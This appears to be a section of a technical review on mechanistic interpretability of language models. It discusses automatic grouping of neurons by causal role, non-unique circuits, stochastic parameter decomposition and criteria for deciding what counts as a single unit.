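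### Automatic grouping

If causal roles fall into distinct kinds, a program should be able to find the groups without human judgement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ADAG* on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using neurons instead of latents. For each neuron, they estimated how much each input token contributed to its activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. They counted two neurons as similar only if both the input and output contributions matched.

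The method found interpretable groups for questions about state capitals, but the researchers had to choose the number of groups. They compared 16 and 64 using the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each neuron is to its own group than to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means the groups are fully separate, and a score near 0 means many neurons lie close to a boundary. The method scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, and none of the eight alternatives they tried scored above 0.27. On this task, causal roles seem to blend gradually into one another, although noise in the estimates could also lower the scores.

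*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instead gives a language model descriptions of the units and asks it to group them. The paper reports that the groups are as interpretable as those made by people, and that they include one for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. But the method ignores each unit's layer, position in the text and influence on other units. It therefore groups units by apparent meaning, and its agreement with people isn't evidence that the members of a group have the same causal role.

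Changing a group of latents and observing the expected effect isn't enough to validate the grouping either, since changing many influential latents might alter the answer however they were grouped. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) controls for this by comparing swaps between named groups with changes to other latents that have the same total influence but were chosen without regard to their meaning.

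### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with fixed units, a behaviour may not have a unique circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough for the researchers to test every candidate explanation, and in all cases more than one met the usual criteria. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could match the network's causal structure, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of the same network.

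Redundancy can give a network several circuits that produce the same behavior. Suppose two neurons each have a value of 1 when the answer is "true" and 0 otherwise, and the network outputs "true" if their sum is above 0.5. Either neuron is enough alone, so there are three working circuits, two with one neuron and one with both. Ten such neurons would give 1,023 circuits. A circuit can also have two interpretations if someone can read a neuron's high value as either "true" or "false".

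Multiple circuits are compatible with discrete units in this example, because the network has a definite set of neurons and the only uncertainty is which of them to include in the explanation. The result about subspaces is a bigger problem for determinate units, because it means a successful causal test may not identify which directions represent a step in the algorithm. It is hard to know how far this extends to language models. There are many more candidate explanations for them, but they handle much more varied inputs, which should rule some of those explanations out.

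### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the network's weights instead of its activations. The weights do the computing, so the hope is that their parts correspond to the network's actual mechanisms. Dan Braun and co-workers introduced a version in 2025 called attribution-based parameter decomposition. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that it divides the network into components that add up to the original weights and uses only the most influential components on each example. Every component was as large as the network itself, which took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the cost by dividing each weight matrix *W* into simpler pieces:

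$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece, called a subcomponent, reads from one direction, *V*, and writes to one direction, *U*. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can find mechanisms that overlap.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a small language model. They look for a decomposition that meets four criteria:

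- The parts add up to the network's weights.
- As few parts as possible are necessary on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the unnecessary parts, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

During training, a second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a factor between that estimate and 1, and penalises any change in the output. It chooses some factors at random and others by searching for the combination that changes the output most.

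The third criterion should prevent splitting. Suppose a matrix passes on a "dog" direction at full strength, and a decomposition splits the matrix into two half-strength copies, one for labradors and one for poodles. If only the labrador copy counts as necessary on a text about labradors, the output will be somewhere between half and full strength, depending on how much of the poodle copy remains. The original network always gives full strength, so the split fails the criterion. Marking both copies as necessary would fix the output, but splitting would then have no advantage. An ordinary autoencoder has no such test, because its inactive latents stay off.

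The criterion also limits how finely a circle can be divided. If a matrix passes on every point of a circle unchanged, two perpendicular subcomponents are enough, and extra ones can't take over separate arcs without distorting the output. This fixes the number of subcomponents, but if the circle has no special points, any two perpendicular directions in its plane would work equally well.

### What parameter decomposition has found

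Bushnaq and colleagues report that these methods recover known mechanisms in toy models, including ones that use overlapping directions or several dimensions. For their language model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, they allowed 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 remained in use, with an average of 205 active at each token.

When the number of available subcomponents was varied from half to four times that of the main decomposition, or from about 19,000 to 156,000, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. In transcoders for the same model, the number of latents in use rose roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. This is strong evidence that the growing count in ordinary dictionaries isn't inevitable. However, the runs may not have found the same subcomponents, and the stable count is of mechanisms rather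 than the features they process.

Some subcomponents also cross the boundaries between the network's built-in components, such as attention heads. One pair of subcomponents works across several heads to make the model attend to recent tokens. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other subcomponents of the same kind had little effect. The head is therefore probably not the natural unit for this behaviour.

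The number of components still depends on several settings, including the definition of "in use". The figure of 6,500 to 7,000 counts subcomponents active at least once per million tokens. In the main decomposition, 9,972 subcomponents have an average importance above one in a million.

Another setting is the penalty for simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network with 64 mechanisms in eight groups, where the mechanisms in each group add up to a single piece of the allowed form. Only one mechanism is active at a time, so eight merged subcomponents are as sparse as 64 separate ones. To encourage separation, the researchers penalise each use of a subcomponent more heavily if it is used often:

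$$\text{cost} \propto n \log_2(1+n)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens on which a fully necessary subcomponent is active. One subcomponent that is active on 1,000 tokens has a penalty of about 9,970, whereas two that are each active on 500 have a combined penalty of about 8,970. The penalty therefore favours finer division wherever the test of removing parts allows it, and the researchers choose the penalty's weight.

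Researchers also have to decide how strictly to test whether the output survives removing subcomponents. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, a measure of how much they differ, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations of removals and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable, but their argument against splitting depends on the output surviving these removals. A mechanism may also need several subcomponents, and combining them into full components takes a separate clustering step based on minimum description length, which has its own adjustable parameter. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used this step because most subcomponents were already interpretable.

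### Differences that later layers use

Supernodes suggest a general criterion for units: a difference between two latents is real only if it affects later computation. Suppose three latents for "digital" have directions with three coordinates, which represent the initial D, capital letters, and the topic. If later layers use only the first two coordinates, latents that differ only in the third count as the same unit.

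| Latent | Direction | What later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| "digital" in texts about electronics | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| "digital" in texts about media | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| "DIGITAL" | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The criterion merges the first two latents and keeps the third separate. Comparing directions would suggest the opposite grouping, since the first two are at right angles and the third has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each of them. A dictionary could therefore contain a distinction that exists in the activations but doesn't affect what the network does next.

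Whether latents can be merged depends on which inputs the researcher considers. The three "Digital" latents in the acronym graph are interchangeable on that prompt, but a request to copy the word exactly might separate them. Hardly any latents would merge if they had to have the same effect on every input. The test also has to include effects on later tokens, because Arora and colleagues found that the first-layer neuron contributing most to a prediction is at an earlier token more than half the time.

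Whether two subcomponents count as one feature can depend on what activates them as well as on their effects. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, one subcomponent responds to "it", and another responds to words that often come before "is", such as "there" and "it". Both interact with the same third subcomponent, and the researchers describe their roles as mostly overlapping. A criterion based only on effects might merge them, but their different inputs are a reason to keep them separate.

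No intervention can distinguish between two dictionaries that produce the same activation, because later layers receive only the activation, not a list of latents. As with the "short" latent, showing that the network uses a direction doesn't show that the direction is a single unit.

Even with the inputs fixed, applying the criterion is often a matter of degree. Suppose later layers also read the topic coordinate, with a weight of only 0.01. The first two "digital" latents would then differ by 0.02 in what those layers read. If this difference went directly into the score for a next token, it would change the token's odds by about 2%. Almost any two latents in a trained network probably differ at least slightly, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts.

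A threshold may still not give a unique grouping. For example, if each additional character in a character count changed the effect on later layers by 0.02, and differences below 0.05 were ignored, counts of 1 and 3 would belong together, and so would 3 and 5, but 1 and 5 would not. The researcher could divide the range in several places, and the criterion doesn't determine which.

The problem would disappear if differences in effect were nearly always either very small or large, because any threshold in the gap between them would then produce the same units. Researchers could test for such a gap by measuring the effects of many pairs of latents on a broad sample of text. The low silhouette scores in Llama suggest that there is no clear gap for neurons on the capitals task, but a wider test might find sharp boundaries in some parts of a network and not in others.
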